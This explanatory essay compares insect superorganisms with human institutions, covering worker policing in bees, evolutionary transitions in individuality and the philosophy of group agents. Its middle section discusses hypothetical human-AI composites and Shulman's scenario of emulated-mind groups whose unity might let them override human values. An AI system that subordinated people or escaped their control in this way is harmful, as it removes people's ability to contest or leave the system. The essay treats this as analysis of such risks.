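# Superorganisms and human agency: when collective and technological systems serve people and when they subordinate them

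## What is a superorganism, and how does it differ from a tool?

A worker ant spends her life working as part of her colony. She digs, forages, fights intruders and feeds larvae that are not her own, and in most species she will never have a daughter. A hammer, by contrast, extends what a person can do. Someone who wants to hang a shelf picks up the hammer because it suits the job and puts it down afterwards.

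Biologists call a colony of this kind a superorganism, meaning a group of organisms so specialised and interdependent that it functions as one organism. Political writers have long compared human society to a single body, because people also live inside large systems that divide work among them. Companies, states, markets and technical networks give people powers nobody has alone. They also determine much of what people do each day. To the people inside it, such a system can resemble a tool like the hammer, a superorganism like the colony, or often both.

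### The ant colony as an organism

The American entomologist William Morton Wheeler, in *The Ant-Colony as an Organism* (1911), argued that an ant colony is literally an organism. He defined an organism as a coordinated system of activities that obtains food from its surroundings, produces other systems like itself, and protects itself and its offspring from disturbance. An ant colony does all of this. It also keeps its identity over time and usually resists merging with other colonies.

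Wheeler's main evidence came from reproduction. An animal's germ line, the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm, carries heredity forward, while the rest of the body (the soma) feeds and protects it. Wheeler matched the queen and the young unmated males and females to the germ line, and the normally sterile workers and soldiers to the soma. In this comparison, a newly mated queen corresponds to a fertilised egg. She raises a first brood of small, feeble workers from her own reserves, they take over the foraging, and the colony grows until it produces males and queens of its own. The colony can also regenerate to some extent. If an experimenter removes the workers from a young colony, a queen with enough body fat will rear another brood. If the colony loses its queen instead, a worker will often start to lay, but she has not mated and so cannot produce new workers or queens.

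The queen lays eggs but does not direct the colony, and neither does any other member. Wheeler quoted Solomon's remark that ants have "neither guide, overseer nor ruler". *Revising the Superorganism* (Canciani, Arnellos and Moreno, 2019) describes one way a colony can stay organized without a leader. In some ants of the genus *Pheidole*, soldiers give off a chemical signal that stops larvae from developing into soldiers. When soldiers become scarce, the signal weakens and more larvae become soldiers, so the proportion of soldiers returns to its earlier level within a few worker generations. Most researchers think this sort of local feedback is enough to explain a colony, but Canciani and colleagues argue that honey bee colonies also have a higher layer of regulation.

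Bert Hölldobler and Edward O. Wilson brought the word "superorganism" to a wide readership in 2009, with a book of that title. Its glossary, quoted in Discover Wildlife's *What is a superorganism?*, defines the term as a society whose organisation has features analogous to the physiology of a single organism. The definition doesn't specify how close the analogy must be, and the two men disagreed about this, though in the book they call the choice subjective. Wilson preferred to include every "eusocial" insect colony, meaning one in which some adults reproduce and others mostly do not, at least two adult generations share the nest, and the non-reproducers care for the young. Hölldobler wanted to keep the word for more advanced colonies, where rivalry over who reproduces has largely disappeared.

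Boomsma and Gawne (2018), in *Superorganismality and caste differentiation as points of no return*, argue for returning to Wheeler's criterion for a superorganism, physically distinct castes, because once every member of a colony develops into either a breeder or a worker for life, the lineage does not return to independent living. Twyman and Gardner (2026), in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, use a similar condition, in which development fixes a worker's caste early and she cannot leave to found her own colony.

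In their model, the reproductive value of each class shows how complete this dependence is. This value is the probability that a gene picked at random from the distant future traces its ancestry to that class today. It is one for queens and zero for workers, so natural selection in the model acts only on differences between colonies. Twyman and Gardner show that a biologist can therefore treat the colony mathematically as an agent trying to maximise its own reproduction. This holds whether the queen's genes or the workers' genes control the colony's behaviour, although one of the results also requires workers to be related to the queen when they have some control. The agent is a mathematical device, and the equations don't imply that a colony has wishes or thoughts.

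### How far the dependence goes

A worker ant depends on her colony to stay healthy as well as to reproduce. Koto, Tamura and colleagues (2023), in *Social isolation shortens lifespan through oxidative stress in ants*, compared carpenter ant workers living alone with workers in groups of ten. Over 24 hours, the solitary ants moved faster and farther, and spent more time along the walls and less in the nest. They also accumulated reactive oxygen compounds, which damage cells, in tissues that function like a liver. Isolated workers of this species die early, but antioxidants such as melatonin prevented these early deaths.

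Bumble bees have distinct castes and so are treated as superorganisms in the strict sense, which on the current definition also requires that workers never mate. But buff-tailed bumble bee workers can mate when isolated from their colony. In *Unexpected worker mating and colony-founding in a superorganism*, Zhuang, Colgan and colleagues (2023) offered males to newly emerged workers after a week of living either alone or in their home colonies. Of the 90 kept alone, 31 mated, while none of the 90 kept in their colonies did. In another trial, physical contact with an egg-laying queen was enough to prevent mating. None of the 90 workers housed with a queen mated, compared with 29 of 90 separated from her by wire mesh and 41 of 90 living alone.

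The researchers also artificially inseminated 30 workers, and 25 of them produced female offspring and founded colonies. These colonies averaged about 14 workers, compared with 137 for a queen's colony. So a worker's nature, which looks fixed, depends partly on the individuals she lives with.

Workers do not always give up reproduction willingly. In many species they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males, and other workers eat those eggs. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, counts this "worker policing" among the processes that hold a colony together. Wenseleers (2009), in *The Superorganism Revisited*, a review of Hölldobler and Wilson's book, criticised the book for saying little about such conflicts, and argued that their discovery caused the term "superorganism" to fall from favour in the 1970s and 1980s. Boomsma and Gawne instead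 blame later writers who had turned Wheeler's idea into a vague doctrine of harmony. On either account, an ant colony's unity includes a fair amount of coercion, which matters to anyone who holds it up as a model.

### Society as a body

The comparison between a society and a body is much older than Wheeler. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes described the state as an artificial man, bigger and stronger than a natural one. Sovereign authority is its soul, magistrates are its joints, and reward and punishment are the nerves that move each limb to do its duty. Hobbes said people make this artificial man to protect and defend natural men, so his state is organized like a body but made for a purpose, as a tool is. The trouble is that the power the state needs to protect its subjects also lets it direct their actions.

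Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher and sociologist, made the comparison into a theory. Boomsma and Gawne credit him with introducing "superorganism" in 1885, as a sociological term, to argue that human societies have properties like those of organisms. Spencer conceded that this was mainly an analogy, and held that feeling resides in a society's members and not in the whole. Wheeler was bolder. He placed human society at the end of a series that began with single-celled creatures, and insisted that everything in the series was a real organism. (He wrote only "organism" in 1911, and took up "superorganism" in 1928.)

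Other biologists saw where the comparison between insect and human societies fails. Ronald Fisher, a founder of population genetics, observed in 1930 that an insect society is more like a single animal's body than like a human society, because only a specialised part of a hive or a body reproduces. Julian Huxley wrote in the same year that almost every moral people had drawn from ants and bees was false, and he saw no reason to think humanity was destined to sterilise its nurses or breed armoured soldiers. Human nurses have children, change jobs and belong to groups outside the hospital. No human society sorts its members, as they develop, into breeders and sterile workers, so none meets the strict definition of a superorganism.

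Many writers still use the word more loosely. Boomsma and Gawne collected examples of it being applied to lake ecosystems, the whole living Earth, humans together with their gut bacteria, and sports teams. A Ribbonfarm blog essay, *Minimum Viable Superorganism*, applies it to any cooperative enterprise, even party planning committees. The essay assumes that members are selfish and will leave once the group stops rewarding them with money or status among their peers. This is nearly the opposite of the strict case, in which a worker has nowhere else to go. The loose usage is harmless unless someone confuses the two senses and concludes that employees are like cells because they cooperate. When applied to people, the word is an analogy that has to be justified in each case.

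### Tools, living and lifeless

A tool is something a person uses for ends they have chosen. The pseudonymous philosophy blogger Hilarius Bookbinder proposes in *Is AI a tool or are you?* that a tool must also increase personal agency. Someone who rakes a lawn is still the one clearing the leaves, but the rake makes the work faster and easier on the back. A comic contraption that staples papers through a long chain of levers and pulleys fails this condition because stapling them by hand would be less work. Bookbinder is unsure about other cases, such as a pacemaker.

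Agency here means the capacity to form aims and act on them. Autonomy also requires governing one's own life by values and reasons that one accepts on reflection. A person can have agency without autonomy. For example, a salesman who finds ingenious ways to meet his quota shows a great deal of agency, but he may reject the life he is leading if he stops to think about it.

A person can also be used as a tool. In a passage of the *Politics* that Bookbinder quotes, Aristotle divides tools into the lifeless and the living. For a helmsman, the rudder is a lifeless tool and the look-out a living one, and in the household a slave is a living tool. If tools increase agency, it matters whose agency they increase, and the slave's work increases the master's. The look-out's own agency makes him useful to the helmsman, because he can see, judge and call out a warning, which a rudder cannot do. A slave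 may likewise have great skill and judgement but no say in what they are used for, because slavery above all takes away autonomy. Bookbinder disagrees with Aristotle here, and holds that one person can use another as a tool but cannot do so properly.

Aristotle's examples also differ more than his classification suggests. The look-out may want the ship to reach port as much as the helmsman does, and his service can end with the voyage, whereas the slave is a possession. Neither is much like the worker ant, which, as far as anyone knows, has no plan of life for the colony to override.

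### Why the two words do not divide the field

A beehive is a superorganism in the strict sense, and it is also the beekeeper's tool for making honey. It can be both because "superorganism" describes how a thing's parts fit together, while "tool" describes how it serves someone's purposes. A thing can also be neither, or be a tool in some respects but not others.

A road network serves as a tool when it gets a driver to a destination the driver has chosen. But once shops, schools and workplaces have spread out along the roads, the same driver may have to own a car and spend two hours a day in it, even if they would prefer not to. This can happen without anyone ordering it, and even though the network is not a group of organisms. A firm can also both serve and constrain a person. An engineer can use it to earn a living and to help build an aircraft, which no one could build alone, while the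 firm sets her hours and assigns her to a project she thinks pointless. For its owner, the same firm may be almost entirely a tool. It is therefore better to ask what a system does for a particular person in a particular respect than to give the whole system a single label, which hides these differences.

As a working definition, a system subordinates people when it directs them to ends they have not endorsed and cannot effectively contest, change or leave. This clearly covers Aristotle's slave, who is subordinate to the household, but not the person with the hammer. The worker ant falls outside the definition, which concerns people and what they endorse. The engineer on the pointless project is directed to an end she rejects, but she is not subordinated if she can argue her way off it or find another job without great loss.

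The definition is provisional, and harder cases will test it. A slave brought up to believe in slavery might endorse the master's ends, but it would be odd to treat that endorsement as decisive. The meaning of "effectively" also needs clarifying. The right to resign is of little use to someone whose residence permit depends on the job, and a citizen with one vote among millions can contest a law but has little chance of changing it.

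## How do independent individuals become parts of a larger one?

Ants descend from solitary wasps whose females each raised their own young. Their descendants became parts of a colony that reproduces as a whole. Biologists call this a transition in individuality, in which units that once reproduced separately become parts of a new unit. Such transitions have happened several times. For example, two kinds of microbe merged to form the complex cell from which all animals and plants descend, and much later some single-celled organisms evolved into multicellular ones. A few biologists now ask whether people could also become parts of something larger.

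### From cooperation to dependence

A transition usually starts when individuals benefit from cooperating. Cells that stay together after dividing may be too big for a predator to swallow, and insects that share a nest can leave one member on guard. But cooperation also lets members take the benefits without contributing, so the group lasts only if something limits this conflict.

Members can specialise once they gain little by competing with each other. A muscle cell that stops dividing leaves no descendants, and natural selection can favour this only because other cells in the same body pass on the same genes. Specialisation therefore goes together with shared reproduction, in which the group makes a new group through an egg or a newly mated queen. Eventually the parts can no longer survive or reproduce on their own, as with a skin cell, which dies in pond water, or a honey bee worker,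 which cannot mate.

Real cases don't always follow this order. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2026) describes experiments in which mutant microbes exploited a simple group and then came to specialize in reproducing it, much like a germ line. The conflict between these cheats and the group helped to produce a new life cycle.

### When selection acts on groups

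Natural selection can act on units of any size, from genes to colonies, if they meet three conditions that the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. The units must vary, their offspring must resemble them, and some variants must leave more offspring than others. In a transition, groups come to meet these conditions, as their members already do.

Selection between groups can outweigh selection within them. Suppose two groups each have 100 animals, and cooperators make up 80% of group A and 20% of group B. Each cooperator's number of offspring is five times the cooperators' share of her group, so she leaves four in group A or one in group B. A selfish animal leaves one more than each cooperator in her group, because she gets the same help and gives none.

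| | Offspring of cooperators | Offspring of selfish animals | Cooperators' share before | Cooperators' share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 320 | 100 | 80% | 76% |
| Group B | 20 | 160 | 20% | 11% |
| Both groups | 340 | 260 | 50% | 57% |

The cooperators' share falls within each group but rises overall, because group A grows much faster than group B. An equation that the population geneticist George Price published in the 1970s separates the two effects. In this example, the difference between the groups adds 12 percentage points to the cooperators' share, and competition within the groups subtracts about 5.

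The result depends on the groups being different. If both groups had started half cooperative and half selfish, the cooperators' share would have fallen to 42%. The gain also does not last by itself, because selfish animals keep spreading inside each group. Selection between groups can keep working only if groups produce new groups that resemble their parent groups and differ from each other.

Suppressing conflict makes this much easier. If the other members could take away the selfish animals' one extra offspring without losing any of their own, the cooperators' shares within the groups would stay at 80% and 20%, and their overall share would rise to 68% in one generation.

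### Relatives and strangers

The biologist David Queller distinguishes two kinds of transition by who joins together. In a fraternal transition, the members are relatives, such as the cells of a body or the ants of a colony. They have a reason to cooperate from the beginning, because helping a relative passes on shared genes, but they still need a group life cycle, a regular way for the group to grow and produce another.

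An egalitarian transition joins unrelated partners. The complex cell, for example, began when an archaeon, a microbe that looks like a bacterium but belongs to a separate branch of life, formed a partnership with a bacterium. Such partners can contribute different abilities, but each benefits from the other's success only while their descendants stay together, so they have to align their reproduction.

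The term "egalitarian" fits the start of such a union better than its outcome. In Rainey's account, the archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and the bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes.

### Enforcement in the hive

A honey bee colony is a family, but kinship alone does not explain why its workers leave breeding to the queen. The queen mates with ten or more males, so most of her workers are half-sisters. A worker is more closely related to the sons she can produce from unfertilised eggs (0.5, on a scale where 1 means genetically identical) than to the queen's sons (0.25). She is related to another worker's sons by only about 0.15. The most copies of her genes are therefore passed on if she lays eggs herself and prevents her sisters from doing the same.

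Ratnieks and Visscher (1989), in *Worker policing in the honeybee*, tested whether workers stop each other from reproducing. They gave colonies male eggs laid by queens and by workers, and found that the bees discriminated strongly against the worker-laid eggs. According to Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, this policing lets fewer than one worker-laid egg in a hundred develop. It happens only at the egg stage, since workers do not distinguish between the queen's and workers' male offspring after they hatch.

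Policing would hardly matter if workers almost never laid eggs, so Visscher then measured how often they do. He chose four colonies in which the queen had a rare form of an enzyme and most of her workers had a different combination of forms. A newly laid egg contains only its mother's form of the enzyme, so testing it can rule out the queen as its mother. Visscher put combs for male brood into the hives and collected the eggs after either two hours or 16 hours overnight. In the two-hour collections, 8 of 413 eggs could not have come from the queen, compared with only 4 of 1,549 in the overnight collections.

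Visscher also placed 92 worker-laid eggs in colonies with a queen and counted the survivors every 15 minutes. The bees removed them fast enough to halve their number in about 27 minutes. After correcting for this, and for workers with the queen's form of the enzyme, Visscher estimated that workers lay about 7% of a colony's male eggs, though the data are consistent with anything from 4% to 14%. Yet only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son, so the workers' apparent restraint depends on bees continually removing worker-laid eggs.

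Enforcement can also make cheating pointless. In *When Resistance Is Useless*, Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004) modelled a worker who stops working in order to lay eggs. She replaces a few of the queen's sons with her own, but the colony raises slightly fewer young. In a colony with 35,000 workers and a queen who lays male eggs 25 times as fast as a laying worker, laying no longer gives a worker a genetic advantage once policing destroys more than 99.8% of workers' eggs. Natural selection should then favour workers who don't try to lay, which Wenseleers and colleagues call acquiescence. They estimate that policing in honey bees destroys about 99% of workers' eggs, just short of the threshold, so the model doesn't fully explain why so few workers lay.

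*Enforced altruism in insect societies* (Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2006) compared honey bees and nine species of wasp. In species that policed eggs more effectively, a smaller proportion of workers laid any.

A later review, *Altruism in insect societies and beyond* (Ratnieks and Wenseleers, 2008), compares these findings with what kinship alone would produce. In a large colony without policing, the expected proportion of workers that lay eggs is (1 − r)/(1 + r), where r is the relatedness between workers. This is 14% for full sisters, whose relatedness is 0.75 because of the unusual genetics of bees and wasps, and 54% for honey bees, whose relatedness is about 0.3. About 40% of honey bee workers lay when their colony loses its queen and policing lapses, compared with between 0.01% and 0.1% when a queen is present.

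Ten species is a small sample, and losing a queen not only changes policing but also leaves the workers with no new brood of hers to raise. But stingless bees of the genus *Melipona* provide a separate check. Their queens and workers grow up in identical sealed cells, so the adults cannot use food to decide which larvae become queens. Up to 20% of females become queens, which is close to the prediction from kinship alone and far more than a colony can use, and the workers kill the surplus. In honey bees, whose workers control the larvae's food, only about 0.01% of females become queens.

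Researchers disagree more about why policing evolved than about whether it works. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* argues that the usual explanation, relatedness, has drawn attention away from the work a colony loses when workers breed. European hornets fit this criticism because their workers police each other even though queens mostly mate with one male, which gives workers less genetic reason to do so.

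A worker insect that never lays eggs may seem to be cooperating willingly when she is only avoiding wasted effort. Someone who judges a human institution by how rarely its members rebel could make the same mistake, since the members may simply expect rebellion to fail.

### Could people and AI form a new individual?

Human groups compete and hand down customs, and some researchers think this has already taken people partway through a transition. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to a journal's theme issue, describes Andersson and Czárán's proposal that a tribe and its distinct culture formed a higher-level unit, a "sociont", more than half a million years ago. But tribe members still had their own children, so reproduction never passed to a few specialists as it does in an ant colony. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in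 individuality between humans and AI*, thinks people are highly unlikely ever to become social in the way ants are, but finds a union of people with AI easier to imagine.

Rainey developed this idea with another evolutionary biologist, Michael Hochberg, in a 2025 opinion article. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025) reproduces the article's opening. Rainey and Hochberg argue that people and AI could become a single evolutionary individual as they come to depend on each other. They imagine an AI system spread across the world that does not replicate, but learns from people and modifies its own code. It would coordinate people's memory and decisions, somewhat as a nucleus regulates a cell, and people would supply the bodies, energy and children.

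The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists the early signs that Rainey and Hochberg see. AI systems already influence people's choice of partner and their access to jobs and education. People train AI, which then affects how they behave, and those who rely on it for memory and decisions may find it hard to manage without it.

These are signs of influence and dependence, which may matter a great deal, but they are weak evidence that a new individual has formed. A single worldwide system has no competitors of its own kind and leaves no offspring, so there can be no selection between such systems.

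Rainey's 2026 paper addresses this difficulty in its account of what he calls autogenic transitions, in which a lineage incorporates something it made itself. Most things a lineage makes never become part of a new individual. Tools and languages, for example, have changed human evolution, but the units that reproduce are still people. A product can also become an independent lineage, as with some cancers in dogs and Tasmanian devils that began as cells in one animal's body and now spread from host to host. Other products might become part of their maker's reproduction. Rainey describes three routes by which AI could become closely tied to human evolution, only two of which lead to a composite that reproduces.

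In the route closest to the present, AI persists as infrastructure, and its makers retain improvements by retraining and updating it. This can change which people do well, and so affect human evolution, but it does not produce a full individual because the combination of people and AI has no offspring. Rainey allows for a borderline case in which institutions let people have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system. He says even this falls short of full individuality unless the combination itself reproduces.

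A composite of people and AI systems could reproduce if the AI systems formed lineages of their own, copying themselves with variations, and then entered lasting partnerships with people. This would be an egalitarian transition, like the origin of the complex cell. The partners might well have diverging interests, so they would need a way to punish or abandon a partner that didn't cooperate.

People and AI could also become parts of a larger individual if children inherited AI from their parents. In Rainey's example, society gives each child an AI system derived from the ones the parents used. A reliable rule for passing on the AI is enough, so it does not have to enter anyone's genes. If families with different inherited systems then had different numbers of children, selection would act on person and AI together. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition.

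Both routes meet Lewontin's conditions in principle, but inherited AI faces a serious practical obstacle. A human generation lasts 25 years or more, while AI companies replace their models within months. A child's assistant would probably resemble other children's assistants more than the one her parents grew up with, which would leave little heritable variation for selection to act on. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) explains that Rainey's aim is to set out how a transition could be recognised. He does not forecast one by any route.

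Businesses might change faster than families. Businesses already vary and compete, but they rarely produce offspring. In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, a short abstract with preliminary results, Schönfeldt attributes this to the cost of training people and transferring a firm's structure. If AI agents held the firm's knowledge and routines, its owners could copy the agents to a new site and hire people to work with them. Rainey suggests something similar and expects such firms to select and keep employees who comply with the AI's routines.

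The comparison with an organism is weaker here, because an employee's children don't inherit the job and the new branch hires strangers. The firm would reproduce its positions, while the people who filled them would have children outside the firm. This difference doesn't help the employees, because a firm that can always hire someone else has less need to look after its people than a body has to keep its cells alive.

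Even a composite that evolved as a unit would not necessarily think as one. An oak tree, for example, is an evolutionary individual but, as far as anyone knows, has no mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what further organisation such a composite would need to be a cognitive individual.

### Metaman, the global brain and copied minds

The idea that people and machines are merging into one being is older than current AI. Gregory Stock, a biophysicist, argued in *Metaman* (1993) that humanity, its machines, its crops and its livestock already form a global superorganism. In *The Global Superorganism* (2007), the Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen described industry and transport as society's metabolism, and an increasingly intelligent computer network as its nervous system, or "global brain". Both men were optimistic. Heylighen acknowledged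 that his picture might remind readers of totalitarian rule, but he expected individuals to gain freedom and hierarchies to decline.

These claims, much like Herbert Spencer's in the nineteenth century, are about how the parts of society work together, not about descent. A planet-wide society fails Lewontin's conditions for the same reason as a single worldwide AI. This weakens any inference from the health of organisms to the health of Metaman. The organs of a body work well together because, over a very long time, bodies whose organs worked badly left fewer descendants. The global economy has no such history of selection among global societies. It may still serve people well, but there must be some other explanation if it does.

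Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes a much closer parallel to the biology. Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, considered a hypothetical technology that would run a detailed copy of a human brain as software. Such an emulation could do a person's work, and its owner could copy it cheaply. Shulman argued that competition would then favour groups of related copies willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. For instance, a copy might agree to be deleted after finishing a task, or to be replaced by an earlier, trusted version before its loyalties could change.

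This would be an extreme fraternal transition. Copies reproduce and can differ from each other, and each starts out almost identical to its original. If r is 1 in the formula for worker bees, the expected proportion of rebels is zero even without policing.

However, that formula describes animals that natural selection has shaped over many generations to favour their kin. A newly copied human mind would have ordinary human motives, and it might object strongly to being the copy that gets deleted. Shulman's conclusion therefore also depends on people or market pressures selecting the minds that don't object. He thought the resulting groups could be dangerous, because their size and unity might allow them to override human values. The same unity might also make global coordination problems easier to solve.

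### Parts and subordinates

We cannot tell whether people are losing control of their lives just from whether they are becoming parts of a larger individual.

Subordination doesn't require an evolutionary transition. The slave Aristotle described served a household that never became a biological individual. Both he and a labourer whose debt to an employer grows faster than his wages fit the working definition of subordination, which doesn't depend on reproduction.

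A transition need not harm the individuals it joins together. Hochberg calls the change that he and Rainey describe "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since in earlier transitions the parts lost their autonomy but more complex and stable forms of life emerged. This is true as biology, but it offers people little reassurance. When biologists write that a cell has lost autonomy, they mean mainly that it no longer reproduces independently. A cell has no values to govern its life by, so it cannot lose autonomy in the sense that matters to a person. Reproductive success also does not show that the parts do well. There are billions of chickens because they are useful to people, and many of them live in very poor conditions.

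Dependence alone doesn't show that people have become parts of a larger individual either. Hardly anyone today could survive without agriculture, but most people would not say they are subordinate to it. Rainey and Hochberg themselves compare agriculture to AI, as a human creation that changed human evolution.

The main danger in a transition comes at its last step, when the parts can no longer live alone. For a person, this means being unable to leave. If children who inherited a family's AI system could discard it on reaching adulthood, they would keep control over it, but its transmission would become unreliable and the transition might never be completed. If they could not discard it, their freedom would depend on whether they could still change what it did. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and Hochberg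 want people to steer towards cooperative integration with AI while maintaining human agency. The two aims are compatible up to a point, but the closer the integration comes to a full transition, the harder it will be to achieve both.

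## Can an organisation have aims of its own, and do those aims count morally?

An oak tree is an evolutionary individual but has no mind. A company is not a biological individual, yet people say that Microsoft intends to increase its profits, much as they would say it of a shopkeeper. If this is only shorthand for what the managers and shareholders intend, someone who works at Microsoft serves other people's ends. If it is literally true, some of those ends may belong to the company itself, and perhaps to nobody who works there. A defender of the company could then argue that its ends deserve moral weight of their own, even when they conflict with its members' interests.

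Most philosophers who believe in group agents accept that organisations have aims but deny that those aims matter for their own sake.

### What a group needs to be an agent

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List (2021) defines an agent as something with states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs, and states that represent how it would like things to be, which serve as its desires or goals. It must also be able to act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. List's example is a person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to get it.

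A supermarket chain can meet the same conditions. Its sales reports record what customers buy, its board sets a profit target, and its buyers use the reports to order stock that will help meet the target. No single employee has to know all the figures or care about the target. The definition doesn't require feelings, so a group without any can satisfy it.

Many collections of people are not group agents. Treating the pedestrians on a street as one agent would explain nothing about where they go. List also excludes workers on strike and villagers who cooperate to provide something everyone can use, because the individuals are still the ones acting, even if they share an intention. But the trade union that called the strike may well be a group agent, since it has officers, rules and a settled way of making decisions.

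An agent also needs to be minimally consistent, or its beliefs will not guide it to do one thing instead of another. Groups can find this difficult even when every member is perfectly consistent.

### Three judges and a contract

Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages under a contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if the contract was valid and the defendant did something it forbade. The judges answer as follows.

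| | Was the contract valid? | Did the defendant do what it forbade? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge applies the law correctly. But majorities of the judges hold that the contract was valid, that the defendant did what it forbade, and that the defendant is not liable, which together contradict the law. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma, and they built much of their book *Group Agency* (2011) on it.

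If the court voted only on liability, the defendant would win by two votes to one, but the court could not explain why, because a majority rejects each possible reason. If the judges instead voted on the two premises and let the conclusion follow, the defendant would lose, although two of the three judges think this is the wrong result. A court may still choose the second method, because lawyers and later courts rely on its reasons as well as its verdicts.

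In most organisations, the connected questions come up months apart. Imagine a company that can afford any two of three things: keeping its prices fixed, raising wages, and keeping all its shops open. One of its three directors would close a shop, another would leave wages as they are, and the third would raise prices. In January the board votes two to one to keep prices fixed, and in March it votes two to one to raise wages. By June it has to close a shop, which two of the three directors oppose. If the company has already printed its price list and signed the wage agreement, it cannot easily reverse either decision.

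A group can adopt a view that none of its members holds. Suppose a charity will open a shelter only if the building is safe, the town needs it and there is enough money. Each of its three trustees doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the shelter. But if the trustees vote on each condition separately, each passes by two votes to one, and the charity will open the shelter.

In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can guarantee consistent answers to connected questions like these if it meets four conditions: it settles every question, accepts any consistent opinions the members hold, counts the members equally, and derives each of the group's answers in the same way from the members' answers to that question alone. Requiring unanimity would prevent contradictions, but the three judges would then settle nothing. Letting Judge A decide everything would also prevent contradictions,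 but it would ignore the other two judges. Voting on the premises avoids contradictions because it treats the conclusion differently from the premises.

Under that procedure, the judges' opinions on liability have no effect. In a second court, Judge A answers yes to all three questions and the other two judges answer no to all three. The judges again split two to one against liability, but this time the defendant wins. So the group's view on a question can depend on what its members think about other questions. It still depends entirely on the members, because it cannot change unless at least one of them changes an answer. Philosophers call this supervenience.

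Because of this dilemma, people in an organisation can end up carrying out a plan that most of them oppose, even though no one forced it on them.

### The case for real group agents

List gives a short argument that talk of group agents is more than a metaphor:

1. Explaining the behaviour of some organised groups requires treating them as agents.
2. If explaining a thing's behaviour requires ascribing a property to it, this is a provisional reason to believe that it really has the property.
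3. So there is a provisional reason to believe that these groups really are agents.

The evidence for the first premise comes from social science. Economists explain what firms do by treating each firm as an agent that maximises profit, and some theories of international relations treat states similarly. Political scientists have often modelled the Cold War as a game between two strategic players, the United States and the Soviet Union. List adds that a profit-maximising firm may fit economists' picture of a rational, self-interested agent better than any human being does.

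Organisations also outlast the people in them. An analyst can predict that an airline will raise fares when fuel prices double, and the prediction will probably hold even if the whole board has changed since prices last doubled. An explanation that named the individual directors would leave out what the two fare rises have in common.

But an agent model can be useful without being true. Twyman and Gardner's equations treat an ant colony as an agent without implying that the colony believes anything. The philosopher Daniel Dennett would count anything as an agent if people can usefully predict its behaviour by treating it as one. List thinks something must meet the three conditions to be an agent, and that successful prediction is only evidence that it does. A firm has a stronger case than the colony, because an auditor can find its forecasts and targets in writing.

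The second premise takes a principle that many philosophers accept for physics and applies it to society. Physicists believe in electromagnetic fields because they cannot explain certain events without them, and List thinks people should decide what exists in society the same way. The conclusion is provisional because a better theory might not require group agents. Infighting does not refute the conclusion, since a company whose directors disagree about everything may still behave, overall, like something that pursues profit.

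### The view that there are only people

In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) suggests that Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who compares young children with apes, may already have a better theory. In Tomasello's account, early humans had to hunt together or starve, and they developed the ability to form a shared goal in which each partner had a role. Chimpanzees that hunt monkeys coordinate their movements, but each wants the catch for itself, so they are more like people who run to the same shelter in a storm. Later, when human groups grew too large for everyone to know each other, people relied on norms they had absorbed as children. Spiegel concludes that individuals "synchronise" their intentions, and that no group agent exists in addition to them.

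Spiegel compares group agents to the laws of thermodynamics. An engineer describes a gas by its temperature and pressure because no one could follow every molecule, but physicists can in principle derive these laws from the behaviour of the molecules. Talking about what a firm wants saves effort in the same way, and Spiegel denies that saving effort proves anything about what exists. However, the comparison supports List almost as much, because physicists explain temperature by the motion of molecules and still hold that things have temperatures.

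Spiegel also rejects the lesson that List and Pettit draw from the discursive dilemma. If majority votes produce a contradiction, Spiegel argues, the simplest conclusion is that the group has failed to form a view. The members can then change the procedure or accept its result. This fairly describes judges, who accept the court's procedure when they join it. But the verdict may still differ from what most of them believe about the case, and for List that is nearly enough to say that the court has a view of its own.

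The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both think that an organisation consists of people and that its decisions can differ from its members' opinions. They disagree about whether to call the organised whole a further agent. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes a similar rival to List's position, in which collectives have only "aggregated" agency and are never agents in their own right.

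Spiegel's account has more difficulty with people who never wanted to join. It assumes that every member at least wishes to belong to the group, whether or not they say so. This suits a hunting party, but conscripts may have no such wish, and an army of conscripts can still carry out a plan. Someone who believes only in individuals can explain the army by adding threats to the theory. But coordination under threat is much less like an agreement, and the word "synchronise" makes it sound gentler than it is.

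The disagreement also matters in practice. When US regulators fined Facebook about five billion dollars over privacy violations, they treated the company as a single wrongdoer. Spiegel points out that such a fine may hurt an employee who knew nothing about the violations but loses her job when profits drop.

### Artificial agents before computers

In *The Handover*, the political theorist David Runciman (2023) argues that modern states and, later, corporations are powerful artificial agents, which people began building in the seventeenth century. People built them to make their own lives safer, richer and healthier, and by and large it worked. Runciman calls the resulting transformation the "First Singularity", borrowing futurists' name for an upheaval they expect AI to cause. Over the past two centuries economic growth took off and life expectancy more than doubled. But states and corporations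 also fought world wars, conquered colonies and damaged the environment.

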